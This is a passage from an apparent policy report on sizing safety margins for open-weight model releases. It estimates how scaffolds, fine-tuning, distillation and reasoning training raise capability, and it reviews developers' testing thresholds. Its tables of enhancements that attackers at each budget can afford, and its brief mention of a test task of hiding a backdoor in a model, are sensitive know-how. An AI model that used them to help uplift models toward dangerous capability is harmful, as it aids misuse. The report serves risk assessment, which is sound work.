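On HotPotQA the best single component gave the largest gain, but on GSM8K it gave only half the gain of three components together. Someone trying to misuse a model would look for the best subset of components, so a margin should be based on the gain from that subset, not from the full stack. A developer who tested only an agent with every component would have underestimated this model on both tests.

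The interference was weaker in stronger models. On HotPotQA, the best subset's lead over the full stack fell from 32 per cent with the 8-billion-parameter Llama to 19 per cent with a 70-billion-parameter version. With Claude Haiku 4.5 the lead was close to zero, as all the configurations scored within a quarter of a point of each other. Apart from the 8-billion-parameter model on HotPotQA, these results come from single runs on 100 questions, and the best of many subsets will often beat one fixed combination by luck. Liu also used small or cheap models and limited them to four short steps per question, so the results may not apply to a frontier agent with a large budget.

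*Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) tests combined enhancements on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. An automated process changed an agent's memory, tools, system prompt and the software between the model and its tools. The agent initially solved 69.7 per cent of the tasks. Three of the four changes helped when made separately, and their gains sum to 11.1 percentage points, but all four together added only 7.3. The changes to the memory, intermediate software and system prompt each pushed the agent to check its work before finishing, so together they used up its limited number of steps on repeated checks.

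The combined gain was therefore about 66 per cent of the sum of the separate gains, in points. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, the logarithm of the combined CEG is also about 66 per cent of the logarithm of the product of the separate CEGs. Lifland and colleagues' rule would give this result with M at about 0.6 if the three separate gains were equal, and with a lower M if they were unequal. This is only one test of overlapping parts within a single scaffold, and Lifland and colleagues meant M for combining whole categories of enhancements.

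No single exponent fits the other results. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) tested revisions that automated methods had made to eight scaffolds, both separately and together. For two pairs of revisions, the joint gain was 6.3 and 6.6 points smaller than the sum of the separate gains. For two other pairs, it was 0.0 and 2.1 points larger, neither distinguishable from zero. In another case, each revision alone slightly lowered a coding agent's score, from 69.9 to 69.1 and 68.0, but the two together raised it to 72.6, and an exponent between 0 and 1 can't produce a gain from two losses.

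*Beyond the Model* (2026) built a small modular scaffold for software engineering and found the same pattern. All the modules together raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.88 to 50.25, more than any single module did, but the gain did not equal the sum of the modules' separate effects. Some modules, such as one that compresses the agent's history, lowered the score when used alone. A tester who tries enhancements one at a time and discards those that don't help could therefore miss a useful combination.

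Combining fine-tuning with a scaffold matters most for open-weight models, because outsiders can do both. *AgentSpec* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning on DeliveryBench, using the money the agent earned as the reward. The training improved the bare model, but adding structured memory afterwards did not consistently improve it further. Training the model with summaries of its own history made it work better with scaffolds. Anyone with the weights can train a model for the scaffold they intend to use, so a model and scaffold that combine poorly now may combine better later.

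### A yearly rate for a fixed set of weights

Lifland and colleagues distinguished three trends. In the first, newer models replace older ones while the enhancements stay the same. In the second, both improve, which is the progress the public sees. In the third, the model stays the same and only the enhancements improve. The third trend is the relevant one for a released model, because nobody can add pre-training breakthroughs to weights that people have already downloaded.

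To estimate the growth rate, they used each enhancement's publication date to calculate the combined CEG at successive points in time. With M at 0.6, the line of best fit rose by one order of magnitude (tenfold) a year. The endpoints give a similar rate of 0.95 orders of magnitude a year, from a CEG of 26 for few-shot prompting in May 2020 to a total of about 45,500 in October 2023. Starting at the end of 2021 instead gives about 1.2.

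Lifland and colleagues repeated the fit for four values of M that they considered defensible. The table adds the combined totals from the same formula and the growth each rate implies over two years.

| M | Combined CEG, October 2023 | Orders of magnitude a year | Multiple after one year | Multiple after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,200 | 0.6 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.45 | 5,700 | 0.8 | 6 | 40 |
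| 0.6 | 45,500 | 1.0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 million | 1.6 | 40 | 1,600 |

They gave only one range, 0.6 to 1.6, and asked readers not to take the central figure too seriously. The range reflects uncertainty about M alone and holds the CEGs, the average-task adjustments and the exponents within categories fixed, so the true uncertainty is wider. Even so, the allowance for two years of enhancements varies by a factor of 100 across the table.

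Lifland and colleagues considered several corrections but made none. Researchers were spending more compute on enhancements each year, so part of the rise reflects larger budgets rather than better methods. On the other hand, the table left out enhancements whose CEG nobody could calculate. They expected these effects to roughly cancel out, but gave no calculation.

A more basic problem is that the data don't follow a single model. The enhancements come from papers that used GPT-J, GPT-3, PaLM, GPT-3.5 and others, and researchers tend to pursue techniques that work on the newest and largest models. Returns could be diminishing on each model while the combined series keeps rising. Lifland and colleagues expected such diminishing returns but could not observe them in their data.

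The series also starts from models with almost no enhancements. The data category went from nothing to 30 in March 2022, when InstructGPT appeared, and nobody can repeat that gain on a model that already follows instructions. Davidson and colleagues suspected that majority voting and choosing the best of several answers were also one-time gains, while tools, fine-tuning data and agent scaffolds had room to improve. A model released in 2026 already includes many of the gains that made the line steep.

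New kinds of enhancement can make up for this. Reasoning training, with a CEG of about 10 by Epoch AI's central estimate, arrived about a year after the last entry in the table. That matches a tenfold yearly rate on the maths and science tests where reasoning training helps most, but one example can't establish a trend.

Lifland and colleagues came to doubt CEG as a unit over long periods. A CEG of 2 has a fairly clear meaning, because developers could train a model with twice the compute in much the same way. For a CEG of 10,000, it is unclear whether the comparison model uses the same training process with more chips or a process adapted to that scale, and the choice would change the estimate. They recommended that future work mostly forecast performance directly, especially over long periods.

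### Why the pace of algorithmic progress is the wrong rate

Researchers have studied the annual pace of algorithmic progress in much more detail than the pace of post-training enhancement. Developers might be tempted to use the algorithmic figures for enhancements, since they are also multiples of training compute. Epoch AI collected the main estimates in a newsletter post on AI software progress. Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the pre-training compute needed for a given level of ability had fallen by a factor of about three each year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker got the same central figure in 2025.

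Estimates that include newer models are higher. The main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used models from 2023 to 2025. For each level on a combined index of AI ability, it plotted the lowest training compute of any model that had reached that level so far, then fitted a line over time. The median line shows compute falling 16-fold each year, and a weighted average shows about 60-fold.

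| Estimate | Yearly gain (range) | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times (1.5 to 64) | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 times (2 to 40) | Mostly pre-training |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times (2 to 50) | Mostly pre-training |
| MIRI | 20 times (2 to 200) | New models, including their post-training |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 times (2 to 50) | All training |
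| Anthropic's informal estimate | 3 times | Post-training only |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 times (4 to 40) | Post-training enhancements |

The trend lines behind the higher figures often pass through only a few models. Epoch AI notes that one level in the MIRI analysis implied a 30,000-fold improvement a year. In another case, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 240 million-fold, over a year.

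The larger problem for a margin is that almost all of these estimates compare different models. Epoch AI gives the example of gpt-oss-20b, which does far better than GPT-3 on MMLU despite using about the same training compute. OpenAI achieved this by training a new model with better methods and data, so someone who had downloaded GPT-3's weights in 2020 would have gained nothing from the new architecture or pre-training data.

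Gundlach and colleagues attributed 88 per cent of the efficiency gains they extrapolated, measured in logarithms, to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training text. Both changes require a new training run. The study did not measure post-training, so the remaining 12 per cent is not an estimate of what frozen weights can gain.

These two changes also bring larger gains at larger scales, so part of the measured progress depends on developers using more compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which better algorithms raise ability only while there is enough training compute to use them, so ability stops rising soon after compute stops growing. A released model's pre-training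 compute is fixed once its developer finishes training it.

Catch-up rates measure how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls. They indicate how long withholding a model's weights can delay others, not how much the weights themselves will improve. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of 3-fold to 60-fold a year and warns that progress at this pace would eventually let people train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors. At 10-fold a year, a new model would need a hundredth of the original compute to match a released one after two years.

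In principle, the catch-up rate also sets an upper limit on the rate for fixed weights. If outsiders could make a year-old model perform like one trained with 20 times the compute, that enhanced model would count as 20-fold catch-up. Published catch-up estimates don't provide this limit, because they are mostly based on models as their developers released them and leave out what outsiders add. The top of Lifland and colleagues' range, 40-fold a year, is higher than most central estimates for catch-up.

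Some frontier progress reaches old weights through distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger one's answers. Lifland and colleagues gave this method a composability of 0 because it needs a substantially larger teacher model. Such a teacher may not exist when a frontier model is released, but one probably will within a year or two. If its developer publishes the weights or sells access, anyone can collect its answers and use them to fine-tune the older model, as DeepSeek did when it fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on R1's output. A forecast for open weights should therefore include a gain from later teachers. This gain would grow as the frontier advances, even though the weights no longer receive its other improvements.

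## From a compute multiplier to a margin below a danger threshold

A danger threshold is a score on a test, so a developer who has chosen a compute multiplier has to convert it back into points on that test.

### The conversion

The developer first picks a dangerous-capability test, such as a set of hacking challenges, and decides which score T counts as dangerous. It then runs the test on plain models of several sizes to find b′, the points gained on this test per tenfold increase in training compute. The prime separates this slope from b, the slope of the test on which someone measured the enhancement. For a multiplier M,

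margin = b′ × log₁₀ M

The developer can release the weights if the model's score plus the margin stays below T.

In this invented example, a model scores 30, the threshold is 60 and b′ is 12:

| Multiplier | Origin of the figure | Margin | Projected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Most enhancements in the 2023 survey exceed it | 8 | 38 |
| 20 | Some enhancements in the survey exceed it | 16 | 46 |
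| 100 | Top of the range the survey drew from its estimates as a whole | 24 | 54 |
| 45,000 | Lifland and colleagues' combined total for October 2023 | 56 | 86 |

The developer can release the model under the first three multipliers but not under the fourth. The 30 points of headroom are equivalent to multiplying the training compute by 10^(30/12), or about 316, so the decision depends on whether the developer believes later enhancements will provide a larger gain than that. Within either group, the exact multiplier hardly matters, since doubling it adds only 3.6 points.

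### When compute cancels out

Suppose the developer tests an enhancement on the hacking challenges themselves, and the score rises from 30 to 42. At 12 points per tenfold increase in training compute, the gain is equivalent to using 10 times the compute. Converting that multiplier back to points gives 12 × log₁₀ 10 = 12, the same gain the developer measured. If the slope were 6 points per tenfold increase, the multiplier would be 100 and the margin would still be 12 points.

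The margin equals the measured gain in points, p* − p, for any rising curve f from compute to score, whatever its shape or slope. C′ is defined as the compute at which the plain curve reaches the enhanced score p*, so f(C′) = p* and the margin is p* − p.

Converting the gain to a compute multiplier and back can introduce errors. If the developer calculates the multiplier with a slope of 6 from another model family and converts back with its own slope of 12, the 12-point gain becomes a 24-point margin. Correcting the multiplier but not the slope causes a similar error. For example, dividing the multiplier by 3.7 to allow for undertrained baseline models would cut the margin from 12 points to about 5, although the enhancement still adds 12.

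Lifland and colleagues made a similar argument when they advised forecasting raw performance instead of compute-equivalent gains. They had used compute because scores on dangerous-capability tests are hard to extrapolate, and a scaling curve at least gives a reference for how large an improvement is. For a specific field, however, they thought it best to do as much of the analysis as possible on that field's own benchmarks.

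Published biology scores show how a margin can be read directly from test results, without estimating training compute. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for developers whose models trail the frontier, lists reference scores for two biology tests. On ProtocolQA, GPT-4o scored 57.4 per cent, o1-preview 73.1 and human experts 79. On BioLP-Bench, GPT-4o scored 20 per cent, o1 33 and the average expert 38.4. If the o1 models are GPT-4o with reasoning training added, as Epoch AI thought likely, a margin for reasoning training would have had to be about 16 points on the first test and 13 on the second. The o1 scores come from versions with safety measures in place, which may have lowered them.

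### Carrying a gain from one test to another

Compute becomes useful when the developer has no measurement on the danger test and wants to borrow one from elsewhere. If an enhancement adds Δ points on a test with slope b, its margin on the danger test is

margin = Δ × (b′ / b)

Converting a compute multiplier into a margin assumes that the enhancement improves the danger test score as much as the equivalent increase in pre-training would. For example, Epoch AI estimated that o1's gain on GPQA diamond was equivalent to about 9 times the compute. That figure correctly predicts o1's gains on ProtocolQA and BioLP-Bench only if models without the enhancement gain about 16 and 14 points, respectively, for each tenfold increase in compute. Checking this would require scores from unenhanced models of several sizes, which METR's template does not list.

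Narrow enhancements violate this assumption. The table converts the highest and lowest gains in the 2023 survey into margins on the invented danger test, at 12 points per tenfold increase in compute.

| Enhancement | Margin from its strongest result | Margin from its weakest result |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | over 16 | 0 |
| Few-shot prompting | over 17 | 4 |
| Memory retrieval | 20 | about 0 |
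| Chain of thought | over 22 | 1 |
| InstructGPT | over 43 | 0 |

The Toolformer row describes one fine-tuned model, whose gain on maths problems would have been a poor predictor of its performance on translation. A developer who uses a gain measured on other tasks to estimate the gain on a biology test has to guess whether that test is more like maths or translation.

Narrow gains still matter, partly because a method tried in one field can often be adapted to another, as Davidson and colleagues point out. For example, researchers trained verifiers to grade maths solutions, and someone could use the same method to train a new one to grade instructions for biological experiments. For methods that an attacker can adapt in this way, the strongest published result is a more cautious guide than the average, though the method may not work as well in the new field. Agent scaffolds need less adaptation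 because planning and correcting errors help with many kinds of work.

The formula also fails when bare models make no progress on a task and an enhancement creates the ability to do it. If every bare model scores zero on a task that requires operating laboratory equipment, b′ is zero, so the margin is zero for any multiplier, even though connecting the model to the equipment might raise the score from 0 to 50.

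### Whether danger tests follow compute

For transfer, scores on the danger test must at least rise with training compute. *Safetywashing* (2024) measured this for many safety benchmarks by correlating models' scores with the compute used to train them. A correlation of 100 per cent would mean that more compute always went with a higher score.

| Test | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|
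| QuALITY (understanding long passages) | 91.6% |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 83.1% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 77.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs (social stereotypes) | 2.8% |
| MACHIAVELLI (unethical choices in pursuit of a goal) | −31.6% |

Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning track compute closely, while scores on tests of how a model tends to behave mostly don't. The study also found a strong relationship with compute for WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, in all three of its fields: biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A developer can therefore expect to find a usable slope between compute and score on a hazardous-knowledge test of this kind.

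Post-training can change the line that relates benchmark accuracy to general capability, so a high correlation between the two doesn't show that an enhancement moves a model along the same line as extra compute. In *Safetywashing*, the slope of TruthfulQA accuracy against general capability was 38.2 for chat models and 30.8 for base models. A margin based on the base models' slope would be about a fifth too small for the chat models.

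Knowledge quizzes are also an indirect measure of the danger that concerns developers. Human uplift trials are more direct, because they compare people with and without access to a model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes a trial from March 2026 in which novices with several frontier models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices with only internet search. To find b′ for such a trial, a developer would have to repeat it with plain models of several sizes, each time with new participants.

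In cybersecurity, the evidence for a single multiplier is weaker. *Cybench* (2024) tested eight models on hacking challenges and tried several agent scaffolds on the best performers. Compared with the standard scaffold, scaffolds that added a fuller terminal or web search helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet and hurt GPT-4o. A multiplier estimated from one of these models would therefore predict the wrong direction of change for the other.

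Forecasters have also predicted cyber scores in other ways. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods by checking their predictions against the scores of 38 existing models. Some methods predicted a benchmark score directly from compute or release date. Others first predicted an intermediate measure, such as an Elo rating, which ranks models by how often people prefer their answers. For Cybench and two other agent benchmarks, the researchers used release date to predict the Elo rating, and the rating to predict the score.

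They forecast that by early 2026 agents would solve 54 per cent of the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation effort and 87 per cent with the best elicitation available. The 33-point difference is an elicitation allowance already in the test's units. The forecast left out gains from extra inference compute, so they warned that it might be too low.

### Curves, floors and ceilings

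The slope b′ is constant only if the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Lifland and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the scores of 11 models on the HumanEval programming problems, from GPT-Neo at 6.4 per cent to GPT-4 at an average of 79 per cent. The steepness of the curve implies a gain of about 29 points per tenfold increase in compute at a score of 50 per cent, but only about 10 points at 10 or 90 per cent.

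A developer whose model scores 10 per cent would therefore measure a slope of about 10. With a multiplier of 100, the straight line projects a score of 31, while the S-curve projects 53. The straight line underestimates the score most for weak models that are about to reach the steep part of the curve, which are also the models that look safest to release.

In the invented example, an S-curve with the same slope at a score of 30 reaches the threshold of 60 at a multiplier of about 160 instead of 316. The remedy is to multiply the model's compute by M and read the new score off the fitted curve:

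margin = f(M × C) − f(C)

This needs scores from enough plain models to locate the bend in the curve. A developer with only weak models has no data from the upper part, so its projection there depends on the shape the developer assumed.

Near the top of a test, the slope flattens again, and the margin shrinks towards zero even if the model's ability keeps growing. On ProtocolQA, o1-preview was only 6 points below the human experts. A small margin on a nearly saturated test reflects the test's limits, and the developer needs a harder test.

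### Thresholds without a number

The formula also needs a value for T, which developers often don't have. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that capability thresholds can be fairly abstract, so testers measure performance on proxy tasks instead. According to *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), readers should at minimum be able to understand easily how a proxy task's difficulty relates to the threshold.

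Many frameworks don't make that connection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined one developer's threshold for biological weapons, which a model crosses if it enables someone with only introductory biology experience to develop such a weapon. The developer named benchmarks it would run but set no scores that would trigger safeguards, and the evaluators gave it 10 per cent on that criterion.

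Uncertainty about the threshold becomes very large when the developer expresses it in compute. If T could lie anywhere between 50 and 70 in the invented example, the headroom is between 20 and 40 points. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, that is between about 46 and 2,200 times the training compute, so the same 20-point uncertainty becomes a 46-fold range.

An enhancement can also make a threshold score a less reliable sign of danger. Suppose experts decided that 60 per cent on a quiz indicates dangerous understanding when a model answers from memory. A model with a search engine might score 60 per cent by looking up answers without being any better at guiding an experiment. A scaffold can also improve a model's laboratory planning without changing its quiz score.

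### How long and against whom

A multiplier for future enhancements depends on how far ahead the developer looks. At Lifland and colleagues' central rate of one order of magnitude a year, the margin in the invented example grows by 12 points a year, which would use up the 30 points of headroom in two and a half years. The headroom would last about four years at the low end of their range, 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, and about a year and a half at the high end, 1.6.

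Part of the headroom may already be gone on release day. If testers left out existing enhancements equivalent to a 20-fold increase in compute, those enhancements use up 16 of the 30 points. The remaining 14 would last a little over a year at the central rate.

Published weights can be enhanced indefinitely, so a developer must decide how far ahead to count post-training gains. It could stop at the date when others offer models of similar ability, because after that the release adds little to what an attacker could get elsewhere. This horizon would be short, since open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. But it would rest on marginal risk alone. A developer with an absolute threshold must instead choose a horizon by judging how long defenders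 need to prepare.

The attacker's budget determines which known enhancements belong in the margin. The same taxonomy divides attackers' budgets into five tiers. Applying the 2023 survey's cost shares to GPT-4's estimated $50 million of training compute gives a rough idea of which enhancements attackers in each tier could afford.

| Attacker's budget | Examples of enhancements within reach |
|---|---|
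| Under $1,000 | Better prompts, published scaffolds |
| $1,000 to $50,000 | Web browsing ($5,000), a verifier ($25,000) |
| $50,000 to $1 million | Human-feedback training as in InstructGPT ($155,000) |
| $1 million to $10 million | Learning from a teacher model ($1.25 million), large-scale further training as in Minerva ($5 million) |
| Over $10 million | Development of new training methods |

These amounts exclude labour and the cost of running the model. They probably overstate the compute cost for newer models, because the cost of fine-tuning on a fixed dataset doesn't rise when developers pre-train on more text. DeepSeek spent $294,000 on R1's training, which puts reasoning training in the middle tier for a developer that already has a suitable method.

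An attacker with more time and money can also make more attempts. Lifland and colleagues collected HumanEval scores for code-davinci-002, an OpenAI programming model. It solved 47 per cent of problems in one attempt, 75 per cent within ten, and 92 per cent within a hundred. On their fitted S-curve, ten attempts are equivalent to about 11 times the training compute, and a hundred to about 160 times.

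The number of attempts an evaluation should allow depends on whether the attacker can recognise a success. A hacker knows at once when an exploit works, but someone following a protocol for a pathogen may need weeks of laboratory work to check each attempt. In the second case, scoring the model on the best of a hundred answers would greatly overstate the help it gives.

Developers rarely settle these questions. The taxonomy surveyed 12 developers' safety policies and found that several described no attacker at all, while others used labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them. Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, set an unusually specific cyber threshold, which describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on compute. But three months is the length of one attack, and the weights would still be available to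 anyone who starts an attack years later. A margin needs to account for both the length of an attack and the time the weights remain available, because the first limits the effort that goes into each attempt and the second determines which enhancements will have been developed.

### The case for using compute anyway

Despite these problems, a compute multiplier can be the best allowance when nobody has tested an enhancement on the danger test, because the alternative in practice may be no allowance at all. The calculation has few inputs, and a critic can dispute the slope, the multiplier or the threshold separately and see how much the answer changes.

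An order-of-magnitude figure is also enough for some decisions. If the model in the invented example scored 10 instead of 30, its headroom would be worth almost 15,000 times its training compute, and only the most extreme multiplier would rule out release. If it scored 50, the headroom would be worth less than 7 times its training compute, and few developers could be confident that later enhancements would stay below that. Between these cases, the developer needs measurements to decide.

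*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) similarly recommends that regulation use compute as a quick first filter, followed by capability thresholds. Developers usually know a model's training compute before they build it, and outsiders can verify compute more easily than capabilities. Capability tests are closer to the actual risk but become possible only once training has begun. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* adds that compute should set a floor and not a ceiling, because the relationship between compute and capability changes as algorithms improve.

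The same rule would work for margins. A developer could start with a minimum allowance based on a published multiplier and widen it if tests on the danger benchmark show larger gains. The developer would need stronger evidence to narrow it, since test results give only a lower bound on the possible gains.

### Setting the margin without compute

A developer that can test on the danger benchmark can set the margin in points. METR's template has two published scores for each hazard. The "hazardous capability indicator" is the developer's best estimate of how a model would score if it had reached the dangerous level. The "early warning threshold" is a lower score, below which the developer is confident that a model hasn't reached that level. The difference between the two scores is a margin that needs no conversion, although METR leaves both numbers for the developer to fill in.

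Under the template, developers should also measure how hazardous-capability scores change with more training compute and with more elicitation effort. The elicitation measurement is more useful for an open release because it shows how much the score of the same weights rises as testers work harder. If the score is still rising when testers stop, the final score is probably too low, and the recent rise gives a rough minimum for the allowance.

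Another approach is to lower the pass rate, as Davidson and colleagues suggested. Suppose the developer counts a task as passed if the model succeeds in 10 per cent of attempts. If attempts are independent, an attacker with 22 tries would succeed at least once about 90 per cent of the time. A 10 per cent pass mark therefore covers attackers who can make a couple of dozen attempts and recognise a success. It leaves little margin for improvements in the model itself, and none for tasks on which the model's current success rate is zero but a new tool would make success possible.

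Compute headroom is best suited to a different problem, the gap between one training run and the next. A model trained with four times as much compute moves along the scaling curve, so this use requires no transfer assumption. In the invented example, a fourfold increase is worth about 7 points. METR's template calls for new tests after each fourfold increase in effective compute. It also calls for tests at least every six months to catch improvements in post-training enhancements, for which it cites the 2023 survey.

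## Compute multipliers in developers' safety policies and public rules

In their first safety policies, three companies set how much a model's effective compute could grow before they had to test it again. Anthropic chose a multiple of four in September 2023, OpenAI chose two in December 2023 and Google DeepMind chose six in May 2024. Anthropic and Google also planned a sixfold buffer below the danger level to cover growth between tests. None of the three offered its number as an allowance for what outsiders might do with published weights.

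### Where the numbers came from

Only Anthropic (2023) explained the size of its buffer, which had to cover the fourfold growth in effective compute between tests. It set the warning threshold a factor of six below the danger level. A model that fell just short of the threshold at one test would therefore still be a factor of 1.5 (6 / 4) below the danger level at the next. Anthropic wanted that remaining margin so that training could continue while the testers worked. The factor of six follows from the fourfold testing interval, but Anthropic did not say why it chose that interval.

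In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI promised to run tests as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in ability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. OpenAI gave no reason for the factor of two and did not define effective compute.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which Dragan, King and Dafoe announced in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), set the interval between tests and the buffer at the same size. Google wanted early warning tests that a model would pass before it came within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a "critical capability level", its term for a danger threshold. A model that only just failed such a test could reach the threshold as the next test fell due, leaving no time to run it. Google gave no reason for choosing six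 either, adding only that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large.

| Policy | Growth in effective compute that triggers a new test | Time that triggers a new test | Buffer below the danger level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4 times | 3 months | 6 times |
| OpenAI, 2023 | More than 2 times | No fixed period | No number |
| Google, 2024 | 6 times | 3 months of fine-tuning progress | 6 times, or 3 months of fine-tuning |
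| METR's template | 4 times | 6 months | Left to the developer |

The multiples in the table may not measure the same thing. Anthropic proposed to track effective compute through measures such as prediction error on a test set, while Google used scaling laws to combine model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute into one figure. Prediction error doesn't change when someone connects a model to a search engine or an agent scaffold, so a rule based on it misses much of the improvement after pre-training. Anthropic and Google covered those improvements with a time-based threshold of three months of post-training progress, which neither company converted into a multiple of compute.

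At Lifland and colleagues' central rate of a tenfold gain a year, three months of new methods are worth a factor of roughly 1.8. If a model's compute also grew fourfold over those three months, the combined factor would be about 7, slightly more than Anthropic's buffer.

Under METR's template, developers whose models are still well behind the frontier would fit scaling laws to estimate how much more training compute would take them past the template's thresholds, and would discuss the estimate with an outside auditor every three to six months. The estimate expresses the distance to a threshold in compute, but it describes the next model the developer might train.

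### Why a test interval cannot serve as a permanent margin

A test interval is useful because the developer can still act on the result. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would pause training and investigate if a model triggered a warning before the next level of safeguards was ready. If the tests had been too strict, staff would write new ones. If the model was close to the danger level, training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place. If it had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and its executives would consider deleting them.

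OpenAI illustrated the same logic with a hypothetical case in which its staff discover a much better prompting technique, update their projections, and find that a model still in training will reach the "critical" level for cyberattacks within six months. OpenAI then halts that model's development until it has adequate safeguards. The prompting technique is a post-training enhancement that changes the forecast, and the company can respond because it still controls the model.

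In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the critical cyber level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company paused two weeks of reinforcement learning intended for deployment and put its largest planned run on hold. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI also made a new form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which increases their compute use by about 20 per cent. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot pause or monitor further training of the copies.

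A buffer sized for a few months of testing is also too small to last for years. The table shows how long each multiple would cover post-training gains at the low, central and high rates that Lifland and colleagues estimated.

| Multiple | At 4 times a year | At 10 times a year | At 40 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 4 | 12 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| 6 | 16 months | 9 months | 6 months |

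Those rates are rough, and a single new method can use up the whole allowance, as reasoning training would with its estimated tenfold gain.

Anthropic's policy said that if testers found they had underestimated a deployed model's capabilities, withdrawing it should not be necessary in most cases, because the sixfold compute buffer would still separate it from real danger. This is the closest any of the three policies came to using a compute multiple as a post-release margin.

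### Allowances inside the tests

Anthropic's 2023 policy also built a margin into its test thresholds. In its tests of whether a model could act autonomously, a task counted as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. Anthropic reasoned that someone could probably raise a 10 per cent success rate much higher without difficulty. The warning threshold was passing half the tasks, which Anthropic set low to create the buffer. It published no calculation showing that this threshold equals a factor of six in compute.

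A model that succeeds on a task 10 per cent of the time has a 65 per cent chance of passing it with at least one success in ten independent tries. Anthropic listed five example tasks, such as fine-tuning an open model to hide a backdoor in it, so a model had to pass three to set off the alarm. A model with a true success rate of 10 per cent on all five would do so about 77 per cent of the time, and one with a rate of 5 per cent about 32 per cent of the time. A model that always succeeded on two tasks and never on the other three would not set off the alarm, although one new tool might enable it to pass a third.

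Anthropic also allowed about $1,000 of computation for each attempt, roughly the cost of eight hours of an expert's time. Testers were to raise this budget to account for known efficiency improvements they had not yet built. This adjustment compensates for part of the elicitation gap, but only for methods that already exist.

METR's example evaluation protocol relies on measurement instead of a fixed pass mark. METR published it as an early working draft, alongside a set of tasks and guidelines for testers. In the guidelines, METR asks testers to correct failures that look easy to fix, so that trivial faults don't lower a model's score. It estimates that a small, experienced team could do this within a month. It warns that the result may be too high if testers excuse real weaknesses, and too low if an easily fixed limitation never shows up as a specific failure.

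To allow for improvements beyond the test, METR cites its GPT-4 experiment, in which its own additions raised the score by 8 points. It says such results allow "very approximate estimates" of what a model would score after more elicitation. This allowance is measured in test points, so it needs no conversion through compute, but it depends on the next model responding to extra work much as GPT-4 did.

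Google allowed for post-training enhancements in its definition of a capability, which in 2024 included whatever a model could do after "any reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning and scaffolding". This is broader than Anthropic's limit of 1 per cent of training cost, since a foreseeable method can cost more than that, but it is harder for an outsider to check.

### How the numbers disappeared

Anthropic removed most of the numbers from its safety policy in October 2024, for reasons given in the current policy's change log. Testing every three months had forced staff to put frequency ahead of thoroughness, so the company switched to reassessing after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training enhancements. It also dropped the sixfold buffer and the 1 per cent limit on elicitation, because specific methods can become outdated as research advances.

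Anthropic replaced them with two general requirements. Testers had to match the effort they expected from attackers and informally estimate how further scaling and research would change a model's scores. The company also began to require a positive case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. It still regarded a precise buffer as a goal, but concluded that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

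Anthropic had introduced the idea, and its deliberate retreat from it matters for any proposal to turn the 2023 survey into a fixed margin. Anthropic had full access to its own models' weights and could test them again in six months, whereas an open-weight developer has to set the margin without the option of retesting.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy completely. The current version, in force since July 2026, has no compute interval or numerical buffer. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly available models every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It says it can't yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

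Compute multiples still appear in Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The company asks whether AI has doubled the pace of progress, so that one year brings two years' worth. If an ordinary year brings three times the compute and algorithms three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain. This measures the speed of the company's research and does not set a margin between a model and a threshold.

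Google has also dropped its number. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) announced a second version, and by then Google DeepMind was using "alert threshold" for the score that triggers a closer review. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, still relies on alert thresholds and a "safety buffer", but its rules for assessing models don't specify the buffer's size. Google tests a new frontier model before its first external release, and tests later versions if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier judgement that the risk was acceptable.

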